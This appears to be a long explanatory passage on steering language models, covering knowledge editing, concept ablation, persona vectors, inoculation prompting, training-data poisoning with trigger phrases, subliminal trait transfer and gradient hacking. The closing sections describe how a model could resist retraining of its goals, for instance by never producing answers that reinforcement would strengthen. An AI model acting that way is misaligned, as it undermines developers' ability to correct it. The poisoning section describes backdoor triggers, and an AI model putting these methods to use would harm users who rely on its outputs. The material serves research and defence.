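Meng and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For questions about similar subjects, the desired answer is the original one, since an edit about the Space Needle shouldn't change the model's answers about other buildings in Seattle.

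| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuned edits generally held when the researchers rephrased the question, but fine-tuning also changed the answers for most similar subjects. Limiting the change to each weight protected those subjects, but the edit then often failed on rephrased questions. Only ROME did well on all three measures. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited by MEND also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine, while ROME left Millikan's field unchanged.

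MEND's training may explain some of its side effects. It penalises changes to the model's answers to randomly chosen questions, which seldom concern a subject similar to that of the edit. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which applied MEND, used only three unrelated inputs per edit, so many possible side effects would go unpenalised there too.

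ROME's edits can also fail to carry over when the question is reversed. After an edit, a model's output may place the Space Needle in Paris but still name it as Seattle's famous landmark. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores the two directions separately, so changing both requires two edits. Volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited form of fine-tuning, but more often rated it as consistent with the new fact.

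These results don't isolate the effect of the map, because ROME also differs from fine-tuning in other ways. It optimises the new answer over several surrounding texts, penalises changes in the model's predictions about what the subject is, and uses *C* to limit the edit's effect on other keys. A developer could use some of these precautions without tracing where the fact is stored.

Later tests made ROME's advantage look smaller. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied each edit separately to an unedited chat model and compared the usual test with one closer to real use. On the QAEdit question set, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5 per cent under the usual test to 58.5 per cent under the realistic one. A version of fine-tuning fell from 100 to 61.1 per cent, and MEND from 94.2 to 33.3. Under the realistic test, ROME did better than fine-tuning on a second set (74.1 per cent against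 56.2) and slightly worse on a third (83.6 against 86.7). Searching for the fact therefore gave no consistent advantage over fine-tuning.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested whether edited models had learned the new fact or only a link between words by asking them questions with the opposite meaning. A model that has learned that Pierre Curie worked in medicine shouldn't answer "medicine" when asked which field he did not work in. The edited models gave the edited answer to these opposite questions so often that the researchers concluded most of the apparent success of editing came from shortcuts. Rephrased questions would miss this failure because they have the same answer as the original.

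Repeated edits cause more damage. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) gives results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, after 2,000 facts were edited in batches of 100. The model's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 51.6, and its fluency score fell from 635 to 437. Only 65.7 per cent of the edits succeeded. On a second dataset, the model scored slightly lower on the edited facts than it had before editing (34.6 compared with 37.0).

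Plain fine-tuning may deserve a better reputation. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that earlier comparisons trained the model on one fact until it was fully learned, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary training instead cycles through all the examples in small batches.

A network with two weights shows why the order matters. Suppose one fact has the key (1, 0) and a desired output of 1, and another has the key (0.6, 0.8) and a desired output of 0. Starting from zero, training fully on the first fact sets the weights to (1, 0). Training fully on the second then moves them to (0.64, −0.48), and the output for the first fact drops to 0.64. If training keeps alternating between the two facts, the weights approach (1, −0.75), which gives the right output for both.

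Yang and colleagues found that restoring the usual training order made fine-tuning much better at editing. They then compared training different parts of the network and built a leading method around the best part. The choice of part mattered, but developers can make it by comparing results, without first identifying where the model stores each fact.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's design assumes that developers should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information each layer carried. They also edited the fact at different layers and measured the success of each edit as

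(*p*<sub>after</sub> − *p*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>)

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At most layers, the strength of a fact's tracing effect had almost no relationship to edit success. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default on GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

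These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task that closely resembles tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

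They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds information to what it receives from earlier layers, so an edit in one layer can override information stored in another.

Tracing was arguably useful at a coarser level. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the last part of the subject's name, where average tracing effects were also strong. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the importance of that position, but found that it doesn't help to choose a layer for each fact. They caution that they studied short English prompts about simple facts, in models with no more than 6 billion weights, and that other methods of finding or editing knowledge might give different results.

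*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar problem with a behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes that distinguished true answers from false ones to identify 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as important for truthfulness. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads made the model more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same to random heads. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in those 16 heads.

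Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. Edits to the 16 identified heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did many edits to 16 random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, although probes had not picked out any of the five. The identified heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

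The map mattered much less when training could adapt the edit to its location than when the edit was crude. This also weakens the common practice of checking a map by editing a location it identifies. If many locations can produce the same behaviour, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show that the behaviour came from there.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats finding where a network holds information as a standard first step for editing and monitoring, but says that this doesn't reveal how the network uses the information. The same information may be in several places, and a part with a strong effect may be only a small piece of the mechanism. The survey also says that ROME and MEMIT caused substantial side effects, which the newer methods AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced by using findings about how activations represent knowledge. So knowing how a network represents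 facts may help developers more than knowing where it stores a particular fact.

### Interpretability tools during fine-tuning

Tools can also help developers control what a network learns from its training examples. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning. They first searched a model's activations for directions that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If *v* is an unwanted direction of length 1, each activation *h* becomes

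*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Removing the direction *v* = (1, 0) from *h* = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). Increasing the first number in *h* then no longer changes the output, so the gradient provides no signal to strengthen it, and training has to fit the examples some other way. After training, the developer stops removing the direction, and the model runs normally.

In tests on emergent misalignment, concept ablation reduced misaligned answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without making the model worse at the training task. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had also kept the change narrow by penalising changed answers on other topics, but that requires examples of those topics. Concept ablation doesn't need those examples, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept inside the model.

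In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues described a different intervention, which uses persona vectors. A persona vector is a model's average activation when it shows a trait, such as flattery, minus its average activation when it doesn't. In their experiments, how far fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also use the vectors to flag training examples likely to cause the trait.

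To prevent a model from learning a trait, "Persona Vectors" added the trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples call for a flattery level of 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 1. If the added vector already supplies 1, the weights have no error to correct, and the level returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. Adding the vector during training preserved the models' general abilities better than subtracting it afterward. The paper tested only a few traits in fairly small models, so it doesn't show that every trait a developer may care about has a vector.

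With both concept ablation and persona vectors, gradient descent still makes most of the changes to the model. The interpretability tool identifies something the training examples would teach that the developer doesn't want.

### The argument from evolution

Human evolution seems to be an example of steering without interpretability tools. Most people want food, friends and status, even though the genome has no access to their picture of the world. One could infer that developers can also steer AI systems without understanding them, if they find the right rewards and training conditions.

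The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded. It measures success by the number of copies of human genes and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. It also argues that if intelligence usually made animals stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other, extinct intelligent species. According to the essay, evolution used many overlapping mechanisms, each of which fails in many individuals without endangering the species.

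Critics of the essay object to its measure of success, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, even if the species suffers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else but, once the whole species carries it, reduces each member's offspring by 10 per cent. Everyone then has 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as before, so the species shrinks even though the gene has spread to all its members. By this relative measure, people who knowingly have fewer children than they could are not doing what selection favours.

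The essay replies that the choice of measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure. That is reasonable if the question is only whether intelligence led to extinction. But a developer who wants an AI system to care about people's welfare needs more than a large population of copies, so the measure matters a great deal for the comparison.

Evolution also had many attempts and could tolerate failures. If a mechanism for parental care fails in 5 per cent of people, the other 95 per cent can continue the species. A developer may copy one trained network to a million users, and a failure in its concern for people would then be present in every copy. Developers can train several networks and compare them, but they can't safely release thousands of very capable systems and keep those whose effects turn out well. The essay's point about individual failures is therefore a reason to doubt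 that evolution's approach would suit AI.

The links evolution built can also stop working in a new environment. Sexual desire usually led to children until people used contraception. This separation isn't entirely modern, since versions of the condom are at least 5,000 years old, according to the essay. One commenter expects selection to correct the problem, because groups that have more children will become a larger share of the population. Another answers that culture and technology now change faster than genes can. A developer whose system enters a new environment may not have even a few generations to correct it.

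Future networks may also form concepts that have no close human equivalent. Evolution's simple signals worked in animals whose concepts of parents, food and danger grew out of familiar experiences. A reward or a set of examples that picks out "harm" in today's language models could pick out something else in a system with different concepts. Interpretability tools could reveal some of these differences, but researchers would still face the difficulty of recognising an unfamiliar concept and describing it in human terms.

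Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training for a different reason. Evolution shapes a person's learning process and innate rewards, and that person's experiences then shape what they value, while gradient descent directly changes the parameters that do an AI system's thinking. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison than the evolution of a species. In judging how training shapes an AI system's values, he once gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight and evolution about 4 per cent. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

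Pope's argument also weakens a common pessimistic argument from evolution, that selection favoured genetic fitness for millions of years and still didn't make people want it. He points out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it and selection had no such preference to favour. A language model, however, may already have a concept of human welfare when a developer starts fine-tuning it.

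Pope's distinction supports the view that training can reach learned concepts without interpretability tools. But direct influence isn't necessarily precise. Training a model on insecure code also changes its weights directly, yet it can make the model misaligned. Developers can therefore learn little from the history of evolution about an edit's side effects, and have to measure them in the network they are changing.

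### Finding, changing and checking

Finding exactly where a network stores a fact seems to add little when a developer wants to rewrite that fact. Knowing the location is more useful when the developer wants to remove a concept and can't list all the situations in which it matters. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which separates a network's activity into features, looks for those whose descriptions match the unwanted concept, and reverses their contribution to the weights. They report that PISCES reduced accuracy on the target concepts almost to chance and was more specific than the methods they compared it with.

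Such a map can go out of date. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that training can change which parts of a network carry out a procedure, even when the procedure stays the same. A developer who fine-tunes the model again may need to repeat the search before relying on an old location.

Changing a network usually doesn't require an interpretability tool. Even ROME uses gradient descent to find the new value, and fine-tuning can now compete with methods that locate the fact being edited. The case for interpretability tools is stronger when developers can't write examples that separate the behaviour they want from a broader one. Developers should still try simpler alternatives first, including a penalty on changed answers. Barez and colleagues note that a plain instruction in the prompt often controls behaviour better than changing the activations, although the model may not follow it in a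 long conversation.

Behavioural tests have found many of the known faults in knowledge editing. Questions about Millikan showed that edits could also change similar subjects, opposite questions revealed shortcuts, and repeated edits revealed damage that a single edit didn't show. None of these tests required a description of the network's internal parts, but each required someone to think of the right question.

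Interpretability tools may help with faults that nobody thinks to test for or that a model conceals. At present they can't rule such faults out. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a network's computations and found no sign of deception, there could still be deception in the other 70 per cent. Explanations that look thorough can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on a type of algebra. One team proposed an explanation of the networks, a second challenged it and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

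Checks that use interpretability tools don't always find more than behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues cite work in which automated investigators gained no clear advantage from current tools over testing behaviour alone. They recommend that researchers state how much of a network they examined and combine the analysis with behavioural tests, including tests designed to make the model fail.

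## Who could use these mechanisms on purpose

Developers could use nearly all of these mechanisms because they choose a network's starting weights, training data and loss. They could breed networks as Belyaev bred foxes, or build networks with removable modules. An outsider may be able to influence only a small part of the training data. The network cannot directly change its weights, but in some kinds of training it learns from answers it generates.

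### Copying the brain's innate signals

Byrnes's model of the brain suggests an AI design in which a developer writes a set of fixed signals, comparable to pain or hunger, and attaches a trained predictor to each. The predictors would link the signals to the network's learned concepts. The essay in Asterisk argues for studying this approach. Its author thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less.

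Songbirds provide good evidence that a brain's innate rewards can depend on learned patterns. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises its own thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised song. The brain also suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate, much as the brainstem in Byrnes's theory stops a predictor from learning at the wrong moment. These findings don't test Byrnes's account of compassion, though. The essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details" and predicts that testing it would require large brain-mapping projects.

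Researchers have built parts of the design. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described a computer model of infant vision that starts with a simple cue, one object setting another in motion. The model labels the likely mover as a hand and learns to recognise hands. It then learns to judge where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look towards hands. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures with two networks. One was fixed by genes and turned sensations into rewards, and the other learned from those rewards. Selection had to find useful rewards, because a creature rewarded for approaching predators would get better at approaching them.

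Language model developers already use something like a trained predictor. They commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the language model. But the reward model learns from human ratings, and nothing in this setup corresponds to the system's own pain or pleasure. In Byrnes's account of compassion, people need such a signal because they learn to read a friend's distress from their own. A developer could add an artificial distress signal, but it's unclear whether a readout trained on it would respond to human distress.

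The essay acknowledges that developers don't train language models in the way Byrnes describes. If language models can become generally intelligent anyway, his model may have little to offer AI safety. Byrnes expects them to fall short and thinks researchers will turn to a more brain-like design. Even then, copying the general arrangement wouldn't be enough, since the circuit he describes can produce spite as well as compassion. Developers would still have to find signals that lead to concern for others, and nobody has shown which ones do.

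### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is much simpler and works on existing language models. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

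Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. As a simplified example, suppose the strength of the Spanish habit during training is

*o* + *u* + *c*

where *o* is how far the model already obeys the instruction, *u* is its general tendency to speak Spanish, and *c* is a new link to the wording of the instruction. Both *u* and *c* start at 0, *o* stays fixed, and the examples call for a total of 1. Without an instruction, only *u* can produce the habit, so it rises to 1. If the model already obeys the instruction at a strength of 0.9, training only has to supply the remaining 0.1. The gradients for *u* and *c* are equal, so each rises to 0.05. Once the developer removes the instruction, only *u* is left. Adding a persona vector during training works in a similar way, but an instruction doesn't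 require anyone to find the vector.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" were much less misaligned than models trained without it. This held for each of three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

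The meaning of the instruction mattered. In the insecure code experiment, telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded instruction that mentioned no errors did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though "You are Alice" protected it less well against learning to write in capitals. A developer can therefore target a learned concept by naming it, without having to locate it inside the model, because the model already responds to the name.

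Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a later test that used reinforcement learning from a company's real training process. Telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable stopped the hacking from spreading into broader misalignment, although the model still learned to hack. The paper also cites evidence that an instruction works better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, which fits the explanation based on surprise.

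### When the unwanted trait comes back

An inoculated model may keep the trait and show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts about writing code could still make their models misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they used training data that could lead GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question asked for a particular answer format. They inoculated the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

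Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. With no further instruction, seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But the inoculation instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced substantial rates. These results varied a lot between training runs. By contrast, a second inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

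Dubiński and colleagues also revised an earlier finding about emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code had seemed to stay aligned when users in the training data requested the code for a security class. But when the researchers put ordinary questions into a similar classroom request, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's.

The formula above gives one possible reason. A harmless instruction with similar wording doesn't ask for the trait, so *o* is 0, but it can still activate *c*. If the model had obeyed the original instruction with a strength of only 0.4, training would have raised *u* and *c* to 0.3 each. The trait would then have a strength of 0.3 with no instruction and 0.6 with the harmless one.

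If this is right, a model should have less to learn when it trains on answers it would already give under the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with false answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, about 12 per cent of its answers under the exact inoculation instruction were misaligned, compared with 22 per cent after it trained on another model's answers. When trained on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite instructions. Using the model's own answers also helped with a DeepSeek model in a similar test, but not with a Qwen model.

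Developers can't easily tell from an instruction's wording whether it will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that different prompts produced in Qwen models. Prompts whose activations resembled those from the inoculated training examples tended to bring the behaviour back. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. However, the study covered only two behaviours and doesn't show that the similar activations caused the effect. An interpretability tool might therefore help developers choose which prompts to test.

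Using inoculation earlier in training has not removed the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe material before the final stages of training. On unfamiliar questions, misalignment rose from 17 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 27–37 per cent with prompts that mentioned a quarantine, sandbox or simulation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by also training on clean examples with neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions, which should teach the model not to show the trait just because a prompt has similar wording.

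### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where outsiders can publish material that the developers may later use. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever it saw a particular phrase. This held at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

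The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models much harder to poison.

The chain rule suggests why extra clean text may offer little protection. In the network with separate paths for spiders and ladders, training on spiders left the ladder path unchanged because that path was inactive. Similarly, clean documents without the trigger phrase may do little to weaken the new link between the phrase and the nonsense. This explanation is only partial, because paths in a language model overlap and further clean training can weaken such links.

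The attack had few side effects because the model behaved normally without the phrase. But the model responded to a sequence of words, not a concept, and producing nonsense is a simple behaviour. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could give a model a complicated goal, or that the effect would survive all the training companies do before release. It also doesn't show that the number of documents needed stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

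A small amount of bad data can also have effects that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations likewise gave misaligned answers mainly when a prompt asked for an answer in the form of code.

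Inoculation may offer some protection against hidden triggers. Tan and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. An instruction saying that the model was malicious only when it saw "an unusual token" greatly reduced the trigger's later effect. The developer didn't have to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but did have to suspect this kind of attack, because instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well.

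### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal. They also found that misalignment could pass this way.

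*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a Qwen model. Before training, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of answers. The figure was 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats, so fine-tuning on numbers doesn't create the preference by itself. Training on the biased teacher's answers to medical questions raised the figure to only 34.3 per cent.

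Someone reading the numbers would find nothing about cats to remove. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary checks of the data would miss the signal. They found that the gradients from such data correlated with the direction used to bias the teacher, so measuring gradients may help developers detect the signal.

### Why copying outputs can copy a trait

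Suppose the student and teacher start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher then learns a trait, which changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let *f*(θ) be the list of outputs that a network with weights θ gives on the imitation data, such as the number sequences. The Jacobian *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight, measured at θ₀. For a small Δ, the teacher's new outputs are approximately

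*f*(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ *f*(θ₀) + *J*Δ

The student learns to copy these outputs by reducing half the squared difference:

*L*(θ) = ½‖*f*(θ) − *f*(θ₀ + Δ)‖²

The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about −*J*Δ. By the chain rule, the gradient of its loss is that difference multiplied by *J*ᵀ, which is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged:

∇*L*(θ₀) ≈ −*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Gradient descent moves the student in the opposite direction. With a step size of η, the student's weights change by

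η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To find out whether this change points towards the teacher, we take its inner product with Δ by multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η(*J*Δ) · (*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, to this approximation. If the teacher's change affects at least one output on the data the student copies, *J*Δ isn't zero and the step points partly towards the teacher. This holds whatever the data is about, because the argument relies only on how the outputs depend on the weights.

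For example, suppose a network has two weights and its only output on the imitation data is 0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂, so *J* = (0.6, 0.8). Its fondness for cats is *w*₁. Changing the teacher's weights by Δ = (0.1, 0) makes it fonder of cats and raises its output by *J*Δ = 0.06. With η = 1, training the student to copy this output changes its weights by (0.036, 0.048). The student's fondness for cats rises by 0.036, although its training data contained nothing about cats. The inner product of the teacher's and student's weight changes is 0.1 × 0.036 = 0.0036, which is 0.06 squared.

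The student's second weight also changed, although the teacher's hadn't. If a different trait depended on *w*₁ − *w*₂, the teacher's change would raise it by 0.1, but the student's would lower it by 0.012. So the derivation guarantees movement towards the teacher's overall change in weights, but not that every trait moves the same way as it did in the teacher.

It implies more about the task the teacher learned. If Δ came from one small step of ordinary gradient descent, it points in the direction that most reduces the teacher's loss on that task. The student's step never points away from Δ, so, to the same approximation, a small enough step won't increase the student's loss on that task.

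### From one step to real training

The derivation assumes that the teacher and student share starting weights. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and its *J* is different. Li and colleagues tested this with networks that had ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 75 per cent of real digits when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.5 per cent, about what it would get by guessing, when it didn't.

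Real training also takes many steps. *J* changes as the student's weights change, so the derivation no longer guarantees that each step points towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports a similar digit experiment in which the gradient for copying the teacher pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for recognising digits on 78 per cent of steps. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

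This small overlap accounted for nearly all the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student's accuracy fell from 55 to 10 per cent, although it still copied the extra outputs just as well. But to find that part, they had to measure the gradient of the trait they wanted to block, which a developer can't do without knowing that the teacher has the trait.

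The effect is less reliable in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it failed with plain gradient descent, the method used in the derivation. A few weights had gradients large enough to obscure the teacher's consistent signal. The effect appeared with Adam, which adjusts step sizes, but only when the researchers trained small low-rank adapters instead of the whole model.

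In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student trained with a standard introductory prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about animals when that prompt was present, compared with 12.9 per cent without it and 8.9 per cent for the original model. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. The effect isn't always a LoRA artifact, however, since small networks without adapters also learned to recognise digits by copying extra outputs.

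Blank and colleagues can partly predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. They found that a teacher's preference acts much like a single direction added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. If adding this direction to the original model didn't make it prefer an animal, training on the teacher's numbers usually didn't either. This would also explain why traits seldom pass between different models, since the same direction can mean something different in each. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites more recent evidence that they can sometimes do so if the teacher answers questions on a wide range of subjects.

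Subliminal learning requires a related model, so it is less useful to most outsiders than poisoned documents are. It may matter more when it happens by accident. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and if the two started with the same weights, a bad trait might pass between them even after every mention of it is removed from those answers.

### Gradient hacking

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used the term gradient hacking for the possibility that a system deliberately influences how gradient descent changes it. The system would need its own goal and enough understanding of training to expect that training might replace that goal. Hubinger considered a system that checks whether its goal has changed and performs badly if it has. Changing the goal would then increase the loss, so gradient descent might not change it.

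The main objection is that gradient descent also changes the weights that carry out the check. Suppose *m* is how far training has moved the system's goal, where 0 is its own goal and 1 is the goal the developer wants. Let *c* be how strongly the system spoils its performance when the goal moves, and let the loss be

*L* = ½(1 − *m*)² + *c*|*m*|

For a small positive *m*, the gradient with respect to *m* is *c* − 1 + *m*. If *c* is 2, the gradient is positive, so gradient descent pushes the goal back towards 0 and the resistance works. But the gradient with respect to *c* is |*m*|, so whenever the goal is away from 0, gradient descent also lowers *c*, which weakens the resistance. Suppose random variation in the training data keeps *m* about 0.05 away from 0 on average, and the step size is 0.1. Then *c* falls by 0.005 per step and drops below 1 after 200 steps. From then on, gradient descent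 moves the goal towards the one the developer wants.

If *m* stayed at exactly 0, the check would never trigger and *c* would get no correction. The system might also protect the check by making useful skills depend on the same weights, so that weakening it would increase the loss. But the system would then need detailed information about how its own weights produce its behaviour, which would require something like an interpretability tool for itself. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such an arrangement.

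### Influencing the training data

A system may have an easier way to affect training if it helps to choose the data, as a language model does in reinforcement learning by writing its own answers. Suppose a model uses a certain approach with probability *p*, and that approach earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the average push towards the approach is proportional to

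*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at *p* = 0.001 it's about 0.001, or 250 times weaker. If the model never tries the approach, training can't strengthen it at all. The model only has to avoid certain answers and doesn't need to know anything about its weights. The same thing happened without any plan in Ward and colleagues' sorting task, where the model never gave an honest answer.

This answers the objection better than a more elaborate check would. Gradient descent can still change the weights that make the system avoid an approach, but it is unlikely to if the system never produces the answers that would earn more reward.

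A system that reasons before it answers might also influence how broadly it applies what it learns in training. If it wrote in its reasoning that it was following an instruction only because it was in training, that statement could act like an inoculation prompt, and the new behaviour might later appear mainly in situations that looked like training. In experiments, language models have sometimes acted in ways that limit what training changes, but mostly in situations that researchers designed to make this possible.

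Developers can limit this influence by adding examples that the system didn't write. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers from people or other models lets gradient descent strengthen those answers even if the system would never have tried them itself. But someone has to know what a good answer looks like, which becomes harder as systems take on work that people can't easily check.
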